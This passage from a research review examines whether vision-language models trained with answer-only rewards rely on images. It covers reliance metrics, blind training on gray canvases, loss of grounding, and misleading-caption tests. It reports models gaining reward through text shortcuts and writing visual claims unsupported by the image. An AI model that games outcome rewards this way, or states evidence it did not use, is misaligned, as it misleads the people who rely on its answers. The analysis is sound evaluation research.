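$$\mathrm{VRS} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffle}}$$

In the example, the score is 54 − 45, or 9 points. A shuffled image is an ordinary picture, so it doesn't reveal that anything is missing. But the score is a net figure, VRS = H − D, where H is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the real image and D is the share that it gets right only with the shuffled one. A model whose answers change often can therefore score near zero if H and D are about equal.

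**Image sensitivity** counts every change of answer, whether or not it helps:

$$\mathrm{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{shuffle}})$$

In the example, IS is 43%. If each question has one correct answer, IS = H + D + W, where W is the share of questions on which the model switches between two wrong answers. A higher IS isn't always better, because two images can have the same correct answer. If a benchmark has only yes/no questions, and the correct answer to each question is "yes" for half the images, a model that reads every image correctly will change its answer half the time. Zafar and colleagues treat a value below 50% as a sign that answers don't depend on the image, which is too strict for such questions.

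The **hallucinated visual reasoning rate** adds the reasoning trace:

$$\mathrm{HVRR} = P(\text{visual claim in the trace and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{shuffle}})$$

The untrained model made a visual claim in 66 of the 100 responses, and in 41 of those its answer stayed the same, so its rate of hallucinated reasoning is 41% of all responses. A detector flags statements that add something to the question and contain descriptive words such as "shows", "left" or "mild", but it doesn't check whether they are true. If a model correctly describes a healthy liver in one scan and gives the same correct answer for another healthy liver, the measure counts that as hallucinated reasoning. The rate and image sensitivity both depend on whether the answer changed, so the rate tends to rise when image sensitivity falls and isn't independent confirmation of that fall.

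### Correcting for lucky guesses

The 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report is a raw ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. It gives credit for luck, since a model that guesses on a two-option test gets half the questions right. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level c from both scores and call the result chance-corrected blind retention:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

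A value of 0 means that the model does no better than chance without the image, and 1 means that it does as well without the image as with it. The table shows the results for an untrained 3-billion-parameter vision model on BLINK (a test of visual perception), the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (a test of mathematics with diagrams), and MMStar.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
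| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The model keeps much more of its above-chance performance without images on MathVerse than on BLINK, although the raw ratios are similar. Many BLINK questions have few options, so the model scores only about 3 points above chance without the images, compared with 12 points with them. On MathVerse, it scores 13 points above chance without the diagram and 21 points with it.

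The correction becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, where chance was 26.8%. Its corrected retention was −2.44, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5. The chance level can also be debatable. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's retention is 0.79 if c is zero and −0.26 if c is 50%.

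Lucky guesses also affect attempts to clean up a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among five options would produce at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions that contain no clue to the answer. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or more expected from random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answers with the image scores zero. The cleaned set is therefore useful for comparing those three models, as Asadi and colleagues recommend, but its scores understate how well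 the models use the images.

### Pairs that a blind model cannot solve

Counterfactual pairs, such as the two K8 plots, avoid much of this trouble because both images have a known answer. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For N pairs, let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a and b marking the two members:

$$\mathrm{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

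Suppose a model is tested on 10 pairs and answers both members correctly in 6 pairs, one member in 3 pairs and neither in 1 pair. Its ordinary accuracy is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but its pair accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

If a predictor ignores the image and always gives the same output for the same input, it gives the same answer to both members of a pair, because they share a question. The correct answers differ, so at least one of its answers is wrong and the product of the two C values is zero. This is true of every pair, so the total is zero however well the predictor has learned the usual answers. A predictor that guesses at random can score above zero, since flipping a coin for each yes/no answer would solve a quarter of the pairs on average.

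In an early experiment, *Yin and Yang* (2015) used pairs of clip-art scenes with opposite answers to the same yes/no question. A model with access to the scenes scored 65.9% on single scenes and 3.2% on pairs, while a model without access scored 66.0% and zero. After training on balanced data, the model with access gained about 5 points on single scenes, reaching 71.0%, and about 20 points on pairs, reaching 23.1%.

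A low pair score can have more than one cause. A model that tracks K8 across the plot but is always off by one grid line also scores zero. A high score shows only that the model responds to the changed fact, so a tester still needs the pairs whose answer should stay the same. Pairs are easy to make from plots and clip art but harder from photographs or scans, because someone has to find or create a second image that differs in the right way.

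Where no twin exists, a researcher can hide part of the image. *Evidence-RL* (2026) does this to test whether an answer depends on the part that should settle the question. Its measure hides a region Ω and records how far the log-probability of the model's answer y to question q falls:

$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

Suppose hiding the relevant object lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, so s is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If hiding other regions of the same size lowers the probability only to 0.7, s is about 0.13, and the answer depends mainly on the object. This comparison could detect reliance on a metal token, which a test with a blank image can't. But someone must first decide which region is relevant. *Evidence-RL* takes its regions from existing object labels, which may not cover what a particular question asks about.

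### Three versions of a medical model

The study by Zafar and colleagues began with a puzzling result from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that training a vision model on medical questions without images improved its scores on image questions more than training with images did. Huang, Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, on either 16,512 questions without images or 115,456 with images. Across six benchmarks of medical images, the model averaged 53.50% before this training, 53.66% after training with images and 54.88% after training without them.

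Huang and colleagues suspected that poor training data was the cause, since an older language model had written the image questions. Text training may also have taught the model more medicine, which would help it interpret images. Zafar and colleagues considered a third possibility, that the benchmarks reward answers based on the text. In March 2026 they tested the same three versions on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (pathology slides), PMC-VQA (figures from biomedical papers), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology).

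| Average over 400 questions | Untrained | Text-trained | Image-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Blank drop (points) | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Visual Reliance Score (points) | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Right only with the real image (H) | 26.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Right only with the shuffled image (D) | 14.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
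| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The paper concludes that RLVR improves accuracy while weakening the model's use of images. The main evidence is that the image-trained version became more accurate while its image sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

PMC-VQA supports this conclusion best. The image-trained version had been trained on questions from the same collection. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with real images, but from 29% to 48% with blank images and from 25% to 44% with shuffled ones. The Visual Reliance Score fell from 25 points to 13, and image sensitivity fell from 63% to 55%. Even with only 100 questions, a 19-point rise in the blank score is unlikely to be due to chance. The model had evidently learned to answer many of these questions without the right image, much like the video model that Brown and colleagues trained on template questions.

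On VQA-RAD, image sensitivity fell from 43% in the untrained model to 29% in the image-trained one, which suggests less reliance on the image, but the Visual Reliance Score rose from 9 points to 17, which suggests more. Text shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, although Zafar and colleagues suggest that the model learned some that happen to work better when the image matches the question. A rule based only on the text gives the same answer whether or not the image matches, so it adds nothing to the difference in accuracy between the two cases. Accuracy also rose from 54% to 63% with real images but stayed at 44% with blank ones, so the improvement disappeared without the image.

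The formulas above suggest another explanation. In the version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used, every test question has a yes-or-no answer. If that is also true of these 100 questions, the model can't switch between two wrong answers, so W is zero and the two measures determine H and D. H would have fallen only slightly, from 26 to 23, and D from 17 to 6. Most of the lost sensitivity would then come from questions the untrained model got wrong with the real scan and right with a random one, and having fewer of those is an improvement.

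Zafar and colleagues also stress that the text-trained model kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy with blank images, scoring 51% instead of 63%. The untrained model also kept 81%, scoring 44% instead of 54%. If the questions are all yes/no, random guessing would score about 50%, so the text-trained model's chance-corrected retention is (51 − 50)/(63 − 50), or 0.08.

On PathVQA, the text-trained version scored 56% with the correct slides and 65% with random ones, a Visual Reliance Score of −9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to 5, so the correct slides may not have lowered its accuracy. The intervals for the other two versions also include zero. The models may still use the slides, because the image-trained version's interval extends up to 16 points.

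The rise in accuracy is also uncertain, since it amounts to nine more correct answers over all 400 questions. When Huang and colleagues tested the same versions on the full test sets, image training lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 63.5% on VQA-RAD and from 65.4% to 57.1% on PathVQA. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain why the untrained model scored 54% on the smaller VQA-RAD sample but 68.8% on the full set. Differences in prompts or scoring may have contributed, in which case part of the apparent improvement on VQA-RAD comes from how the untrained model was tested.

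The fall of 8.4 points in overall image sensitivity is larger, but Zafar and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. A rough calculation that treats the two percentages as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The text-trained version's sensitivity was slightly higher than the untrained model's, so an outcome reward alone doesn't produce the fall. Either the training questions also matter, or the fall may be particular to one training run, since the study has only one run of each kind.

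Sensitivity can also fall without the model using images less. In Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the study, the researchers write that a model that relies on the image should answer differently when someone swaps it. But about half of the 8.4-point fall comes from W, the switches between two wrong answers, which dropped from 7.4% to 3.3% of questions. That drop may only mean that the model became more consistent. Most of the other half comes from H, which fell by 3.6 points. This part fits the researchers' interpretation better, because the share of questions that the model got right whichever image it saw rose from about 30% to 36%.

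Results on the shuffled images can't show whether a model's answer depends on the scan, because the study has no answer key for those images. If a model says "normal" for two different scans, it may have ignored both or read both correctly. A counterfactual pair would distinguish these cases, because the second scan would have a known answer that differs from the first scan's.

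## What vision models learn when only the answer is rewarded

A blind test shows whether a trained model needs an image to answer a question, but not where its improvement came from. To find that out, researchers remove the images during reinforcement learning and put them back for the test, a method called blind training. If the model improves nearly as much as it does with ordinary training, most of the ordinary gain didn't depend on the training images.

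### Training on gray canvases

Ye and colleagues tried this on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision model with 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems and rewarded only correct answers. Depending on the condition, each question came with the real diagram, a written caption, a plain gray canvas, or nothing. An untrained copy of the model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. They ran each condition three times.

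The table shows the untrained model's accuracy on 601 held-out problems and the average gain after training, in percentage points.

| Trained with | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with gray canvases | Tested without images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 17.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
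| Gray canvases | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

When tested with real diagrams, the models trained on gray canvases improved 52% as much as those trained on real diagrams. Gains were similar across runs, at 10.6 to 13.6 points after gray training and 22.3 to 24.8 points after ordinary training. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, gray training produced 78% of the ordinary gain (95% interval 64% to 92%). That model started at 23.5% and reached 48.3% after training on real diagrams and 42.8% after training on gray canvases, with one run of each.

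The gray-trained models saw no diagrams during reinforcement learning, yet surprisingly, their improvement almost disappears when the test has no diagrams either (two right-hand columns).

This makes sense if solving a problem takes two skills, reading the diagram and working out the answer. Suppose a model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and then works out the right answer 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If blind training raises the 30% to 50% and leaves reading unchanged, accuracy rises to 30%. Without a diagram, the model lacks the information it needs to work out the answer, so getting better at that step hardly helps. The rates for each skill are invented, but the resulting accuracies are close to the measured 17.5% and 30.0%.

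A gain can therefore depend on having images at test even if the model didn't learn it from images. The gray-trained models' blank drop rose from 8.5 points to about 19.5, although their training contained no diagrams. So a rise in the blank drop that suggests more reliance on diagrams doesn't show that the model learned to read them better from examples in training.

The models learned, in part, to finish with an answer that the grading program could find. For 104 of the 601 problems, the program could extract no answer from the untrained model's response. By a rough calculation, these problems account for about a third of the gray-trained models' gain. Formatting doesn't explain the whole gain, because gray training still added 10.1 points on the other 497 problems, compared with 20.0 for ordinary training.

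Some of the remaining 11.3-point difference between ordinary and gray training may come from extra practice at calculating rather than from better vision. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and real diagrams produce more of these groups because they make more answers correct. If every training problem were as hard as the average test problem, real diagrams would produce mixed answers in about 62% of groups of five, and gray canvases in about 38%.

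Tests of plot reading alone support that suspicion. Ye and colleagues used 300 pairs of plots that already mark the target, so the model only has to read its value. The untrained 3B model solved 32.0% of the pairs. Ordinary training added 14.3 percentage points and gray training 13.8, so the models improved at a visual task whether or not they had practised on images. They probably had much of the ability already and learned to turn it into correct answers more often.

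Ordinary training made little difference on the 600 pairs of coordinate plots in which the model must first find a named point. Gray training lowered the score on these pairs by 2.8 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.5. The diagrams may have helped the model keep its ability to find points without measurably improving it.

### Blank images, wrong images and missing text

A model can at least detect that a gray canvas is empty, but Zhang and colleagues also tried misleading images. They trained the same two sizes of model on Geometry3K in four ways: with the original problems, with blank images, with images taken at random from other problems, and with the original images but most of the text removed. For the last, they deleted the stated conditions and the question, sometimes leaving only an instruction to answer step by step. Some diagrams still showed what to find, for instance with a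 question mark beside the unknown length.

They then tested every model on four benchmarks of mathematics with images, using the original images and text.

| Model and training | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, untrained | 18.19% | 34.82% | 51.40% | 54.48% | 39.72% |
| 3B, original data | 22.73% | 37.72% | 58.40% | 60.11% | 44.74% |
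| 3B, blank images | 20.95% | 35.10% | 56.40% | 56.55% | 42.25% |
| 3B, random images | 20.86% | 35.76% | 58.00% | 55.17% | 42.45% |
| 3B, text removed | 19.97% | 35.53% | 58.50% | 55.34% | 42.34% |
| 7B, untrained | 27.70% | 45.20% | 67.00% | 63.68% | 50.89% |
| 7B, original data | 28.13% | 47.56% | 70.00% | 68.39% | 53.52% |
| 7B, blank images | 28.39% | 48.86% | 68.50% | 66.84% | 53.15% |
| 7B, random images | 27.27% | 49.90% | 71.40% | 68.33% | 54.23% |
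| 7B, text removed | 26.81% | 49.39% | 70.10% | 67.76% | 53.51% |

With the 3B model, each kind of damaged data produced between 50% and 54% of the ordinary gain, close to the 52% that Ye and colleagues found. With the 7B model, blank images produced 86% of the ordinary gain, and random images produced a larger gain than the original images.

A cautious reading of the last result is that matching the images to the questions made no detectable difference to the larger model's average. Random images beat the original ones by 0.7 points on average, and they did so on only two of the four benchmarks. On MathVista, which has 1,000 questions, the difference was 14 questions. The table gives no margins of error, and the whole ordinary gain at this model size is only 2.6 points, so a small fluctuation changes the percentages a lot.

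Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly strengthens the reasoning that the language model already had, and doesn't make good use of the training images. Clues in the wording may not fully explain the gains from training on blank images, because models trained without most of the text had few such clues and gained as much. Whatever causes the gains across the damaged versions seems to require neither a complete question nor a matching image. It could be practice at writing an orderly solution, or learning to state the answer in the expected form.

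The effect also appeared with other training data. On MMR1-V0, a collection of 7,000 varied mathematics problems, training with blank images produced 83% of the average gain from ordinary training for 3B models and 88% for 7B models. CLEVR's questions are about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so a model given a blank image can only guess. Even so, 3B models trained on CLEVR with blank images gained 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 3.5 points with the real scenes.

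In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study of physics problems, blind training also raised scores, even though the training problems were meant to require the image. On the MathVerse and MMK12 benchmarks, it often produced a large part of the gain from ordinary training, and in several settings its best score was comparable to or slightly higher than that of ordinary training. But on PhyX and OlympiadBench, training with real images was clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model. The share of the gain that depends on training images therefore varies with the model and the test, so the share found on Geometry3K doesn't apply generally.

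Results on MathVerse suggest that ordinary training helps most when more of the problem is given in text. The benchmark has several versions of its problems, which move information from the text into the diagram. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the version with the most text, but by only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the three versions with less text.

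### Did training make the models blind?

Blind training concerns what a model learns from. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine a separate question, whether a trained model ignores its images, and report evidence that it does. They trained two versions of the 7B model, one with GRPO and one with a variant called DAPO, on ViRL39K, a large collection of image questions, with real images throughout. They then tested both versions on six benchmarks with the images removed or replaced by plain black or white ones.

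| Average over six benchmarks | Original images | Black or white images | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 43.0% | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

Without images, the GRPO model's accuracy fell by 3.7 points, to 94% of what it was with them. The DAPO model did slightly better without images, and its MathVista score rose from 61.9% to 65.4% with a plain black or white image. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on outcomes leads models to exploit patterns in the language and treat images as noise.

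The table has no blind score for the untrained model, so the small drops are weak evidence of what training changed. Gao and colleagues tested the untrained model with random patches of each image hidden, which lowered its average from 42.9% to 27.5%. But they don't report results on that test for the trained GRPO and DAPO models, and hiding parts of an image can mislead a model in ways that removing it can't.

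The GRPO model scored 58.3% without images, 15 points more than the untrained model scored with them. Unless the untrained model does better without images than with them, at least 15 of the 19 points gained in training are available from text alone. Many of these points may again reflect the form of the answers. Gao and colleagues report 55.9% for the untrained model on MathVista, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 67.0% and Ye and colleagues 68.2%, both higher than the 65.5% that Gao and colleagues report after GRPO training.

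Zhang and colleagues provide the missing comparison by testing trained and untrained models in the same way. The scores are averages over their four benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Blank images | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, untrained | 39.72% | 23.82% | 15.90 |
| 3B, ordinary training | 44.74% | 26.12% | 18.62 |
| 7B, untrained | 50.89% | 29.20% | 21.69 |
| 7B, ordinary training | 53.52% | 30.68% | 22.84 |

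Without images, the 7B model kept 57% of its accuracy both before and after training, while the 3B model kept 60% before and 58% after. Training therefore didn't make these models rely less on images. The accuracy drop without images was slightly larger after training, but this doesn't show that the models learned to use images more carefully, since the drop can grow when only calculation improves.

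The two studies also report different results for trained models without images. On MathVista, Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-trained 7B model fell from 70.0% to 33.4% with blank images, while Gao and colleagues' fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Differences in training data might explain part of this. But Ye and colleagues briefly trained a 7B model on a mixture that was two-thirds ViRL39K, and it scored only 36.7% on MathVista without images. Results on Geometry3K conflict in a similar way. Gao and colleagues report 37.8% with plain images, while Ye and colleagues' ordinarily trained 7B model scored 12.5% with gray canvases.

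The sample responses that Gao and colleagues print raise a further doubt. One question, which depends on a bar chart, asks how many items sold fewer than five units in at least one store. The response produced without any image names the items on the chart and gives sales of 6 and 3 for one, 9 and 5 for another, and 5 and 7 for a third. The response produced with the chart has the same names and numbers. In another example, the question is only "Find x", yet the responses with and without the diagram both use the length 8√3.

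Gao and colleagues call these details hallucinated, but a model is very unlikely to invent a chart's labels and values correctly. It could have memorised the questions or been given the images by mistake, or another language model could have added the details when it shortened the responses for publication. The results table also has an error. It gives the GRPO model's text-only score on MathVista as 34.1%, but the stated drop of 3.5 points implies 62.0%. Until someone repeats these blind tests with the untrained model included, they are weak evidence that outcome rewards make models ignore images.

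### A measured loss

The best evidence that models can lose the ability to read images, rather than just learn little from them, comes from the two long runs by Ye and colleagues, which trained the 3B model on real diagrams for 400 steps. The earlier summary compared only the start and end of these runs, but the intermediate scores show that results on the benchmark and the named-point pairs didn't rise and fall together.

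| Step | Benchmark, run 1 | Benchmark, run 2 | Named-point pairs, run 1 | Named-point pairs, run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 150 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By step 400, the score on pairs was 4.8 points below the untrained model's in the first run and 4.2 points below in the second. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, the second only narrowly. The fall from step 100 was larger, at 7.0 and 5.2 points. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion".

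Most of the loss came after the benchmark score peaked at step 200. A developer who kept that version would have had a model about as good at finding points as the untrained one. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the benchmark score barely changed, from 43.1% to 43.6%, while the pair score fell by 7 points. Over the same steps, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

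Ye and colleagues caution that these runs don't isolate a cause. The long runs updated the part of the model that encodes images, used unfiltered problems, and included a reward for format. All three features were already present at step 100, when the pair score was slightly above its starting level, so they weren't enough to cause the loss without longer training. But the loss might not have occurred in a long run with the image encoder frozen.

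Repetition may matter too. Each of the 400 steps used 512 problems, and Geometry3K has about 2,100 for training, so the model saw each problem roughly 100 times. Since the benchmark score also fell after step 200, some of the damage may be ordinary overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. No one repeated the run with gray canvases instead of diagrams to test whether the diagrams affected the damage.

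### The same mistakes in different runs

In the three shorter runs on gray canvases, Ye and colleagues found a clue to how such losses happen. Each run lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved and gained 22 to 24 others. Thirty-nine of the lost pairs were the same in all three runs, whereas random losses would have had hardly any pairs in common.

On 40 plots, all three models were wrong, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. The most common mistake, made 14 times, was to answer 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. In 21 cases, including those 14, the answer was one grid line too high if we don't count zero as a grid line.

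These mistakes look more like misreading the plot than ignoring it. Training on Geometry3K might encourage them, because its problems usually ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so a model could become less inclined to write a minus sign. Ye and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that at least one model trained on real diagrams gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 39 plots, so the gray canvases alone can't be responsible. The runs used different random seeds but started from the same model, and training seems to have pushed them all towards errors that this model was already close to making.

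### Losses and gains elsewhere

Ye and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on forgetting. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available reasoning models and found that most did worse than their starting models on tests of perception, such as recognising shapes or reading text. Many of these models had also gone through other kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding only the final answer. Some low scores have causes other than poor vision. Vision-R1-7B, for example, scored exactly zero on a test of questions about diagrams where its starting model scored 67.6%, which suggests that the grader couldn't read its answers.

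Their own training experiment is more informative. They trained the 7B model only on reasoning problems and rewarded accuracy and format, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on reasoning only | Trained with general data mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA (marking a described region) | 65.13% | 57.58% | 67.24% |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.49% | 38.55% | 39.72% |
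| MMBench (general image questions) | 71.82% | 77.84% | 78.52% |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 50.82% | 62.45% | 61.97% |
| MathVerse | 26.29% | 40.74% | 40.83% |

The model lost 7.6 points on LISA but gained 6.0 on MMBench and 11.6 on VizWiz, so its vision didn't decline on every task. LISA requires the model to mark out a region of an image, which is unlike answering a mathematics problem. The model may have forgotten how to produce that kind of output as well as how to find the region. A method that mixes in general image tasks and adjusts their weight during training (right-hand column) prevented the loss on LISA without lowering the mathematics score. Simpler mixtures also kept LISA near 65%, so including other tasks seems to matter more than their exact weighting.

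Losses of this kind can happen because nothing in training exercises the skill, even if the model never finds a shortcut that lets it answer without the evidence. A developer could address this forgetting by adding unrelated image tasks, but that wouldn't remove a shortcut from the original problems.

Ordinary training can also improve a model's use of images. Ye and colleagues measured a 3.5-point rise (interval 1.3 to 5.8) on named-point pairs at 7B after training on real diagrams, and a 3.8-point rise on a second set of 600 pairs made in the same way. Gray training raised the two scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. In the same pair of runs, gray training recovered 78% of the benchmark gain. So training on real images can slightly improve how a model reads plots, even when most of the benchmark gain is available without them.

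The evidence is too limited to conclude that larger models gain and smaller ones lose. The 3B model's 1.8-point gain after 100 steps has an interval from −0.7 to 4.4, which overlaps the larger model's. Ye and colleagues had only one 7B run of each kind, and they didn't train the 7B model on Geometry3K for 400 steps.

A model's abilities before reinforcement learning may matter more than its size. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on written descriptions that contain the same information. Reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception when the model had first learned to reason well from text. Without that preparation, the model improved modestly on both diagrams and descriptions.

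The two-skill calculation suggests why. If a model works out the right answer from only 30% of the diagrams it reads correctly, reading ten more diagrams correctly in every hundred gives it three more correct answers. If it works out the right answer from 80%, the same improvement gives it eight. Better reading therefore increases the outcome reward more once the model can calculate well, provided the problems can't be solved without the diagram.

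## Long reasoning, misleading text and answers that part from the stated reasons

The two-skill calculation treats reading an image and working out the answer as separate steps. In practice a model does both while it writes, and as it writes, more and more of its input is its own text. It picks each token from a distribution that depends on the image I, the question q and everything it has written so far:

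$$P(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

As a model reasons, its written reasoning grows while the image and the question stay the same length. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If the image takes up 300 tokens, the question takes up 100, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the image gets 75% of the attention at the start and 25% after 800 tokens of reasoning. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the weights always sum to one, so the reasoning can get more attention only if other tokens get less.

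The model's own text can also replace the image as a source. Once a model has written that a bar on a chart is at 7.4, it can copy the number from that sentence. If the number is wrong, later steps repeat the mistake unless the model looks at the chart again.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested whether long reasoning harms vision models. They took three open reasoning models from 2025 and interrupted their reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks. At each point they added a sentence saying that time was up and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. But on MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on seeing details, final accuracy was more than 2 points below its peak, a drop that erased most of the gain from reasoning.

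They then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by cause, and checked whether stopping the model earlier would have produced the right answer.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of all errors, recoverable by stopping earlier | Recoverable fraction of this type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception, such as misreading a chart | 55.2% | 32.4% | 59% |
| Logic | 33.1% | 8.4% | 25% |
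| Knowledge | 11.7% | 3.8% | 32% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models often see correctly at first and then reason their way to a wrong answer. The recoverable fractions exaggerate how often this happens, because an error counts as recoverable if the model was right at any stopping point. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that ends up wrong after changing its answer must have been right at some point. The fractions also leave out questions on which further reasoning corrected a wrong answer. The drop of about 2 points from the peak includes both kinds of change, so it is a better guide to how much further reasoning hurts accuracy.

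One of their examples asks for the total American profit of the top three industries on a chart. With full reasoning, Vision-R1 adds three figures and gets 22.7. When stopped early, it gives the correct answer, 20.5, even though it has written down the figures for only one industry. The arithmetic in the trace therefore didn't produce the correct answer.

Suppressing the reasoning gives mixed results. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested this on five models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning. On four spatial benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in either direction. The fifth, Spatial-MM Multihop, has about 310 questions that take at least two steps. When they reasoned, all five models scored between 50% and 58% on it, below their starting model's 61%. Without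 reasoning, two models, SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, recovered to about 61%. SpaceR's gain was 19 questions, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is odd that reasoning hurt most on the questions that seem to need it.

### Does fading attention matter?

Tian and colleagues attribute the late errors to "visual forgetting". When Vision-R1 worked on one randomly chosen geometry problem, the share of its attention going to the image became negligible within about 250 tokens. To test whether this mattered, they interrupted the reasoning at four points and either showed the image again or inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both sharply increased attention to the image. Showing the image again raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points on average across models and benchmarks.

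Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to cause the decline in attention to the image. *Remember-R1* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to keep using the image, and attention falls in both as the reasoning goes on.

The decline may also be mostly harmless. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found the same pattern in eight newer models of 2 to 38 billion parameters, with attention to the image peaking in the first few tens of tokens. They then deleted the image from the model's memory partway through the response, so later tokens could not attend to it. This removed up to 59% of the input tokens with very little loss of accuracy, and up to 65% on video benchmarks with no loss.

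Presumably the models had already carried what they needed from the image into their text and the internal states of earlier tokens, which the deletion left in place, much as a person can put a diagram away after copying down its measurements. So a falling attention curve does not by itself show that a model neglects the evidence. The results of the two interventions are compatible. Deleting the image shows that these models seldom need to go back to it, and showing it again suggests that going back would sometimes catch a mistake. But a gain of 1.5 points is too small to support Tian and colleagues' claim that visual forgetting is the fundamental limit on reasoning about images.

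### Wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts

A more direct test of whether text outweighs an image is to make them disagree. Zhao and colleagues did this with questions about counting and the positions of objects. In the wrong-caption test, they put a false description before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" when the picture shows a different number. In the wrong-thought test, they put the false statement at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there.

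Misleading captions and wrong opening thoughts both lowered accuracy substantially in the open models. After a wrong opening thought, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "but I could be wrong" after the caption, or "but I think" after the opening thought, reversed much of the effect.

The control conditions rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text confuses the models. The caption "This is an image." barely changed accuracy, and a correct caption raised it. Adding a disclaimer to a correct caption lowered accuracy again. The models were apparently adjusting their trust in the caption to how confident it sounded, although they could have checked it against the picture. When Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to the wrong-caption questions, each model picked it less than 10% of the time on average and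 accuracy fell slightly, so the models were not simply unsure and forced to choose.

A test without answer options gives exact figures and includes the starting models. The model is given a description such as "girl with pink shirt eating at the table" and must draw a box around the right object. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The planted text describes the object as being on the opposite side of the picture.

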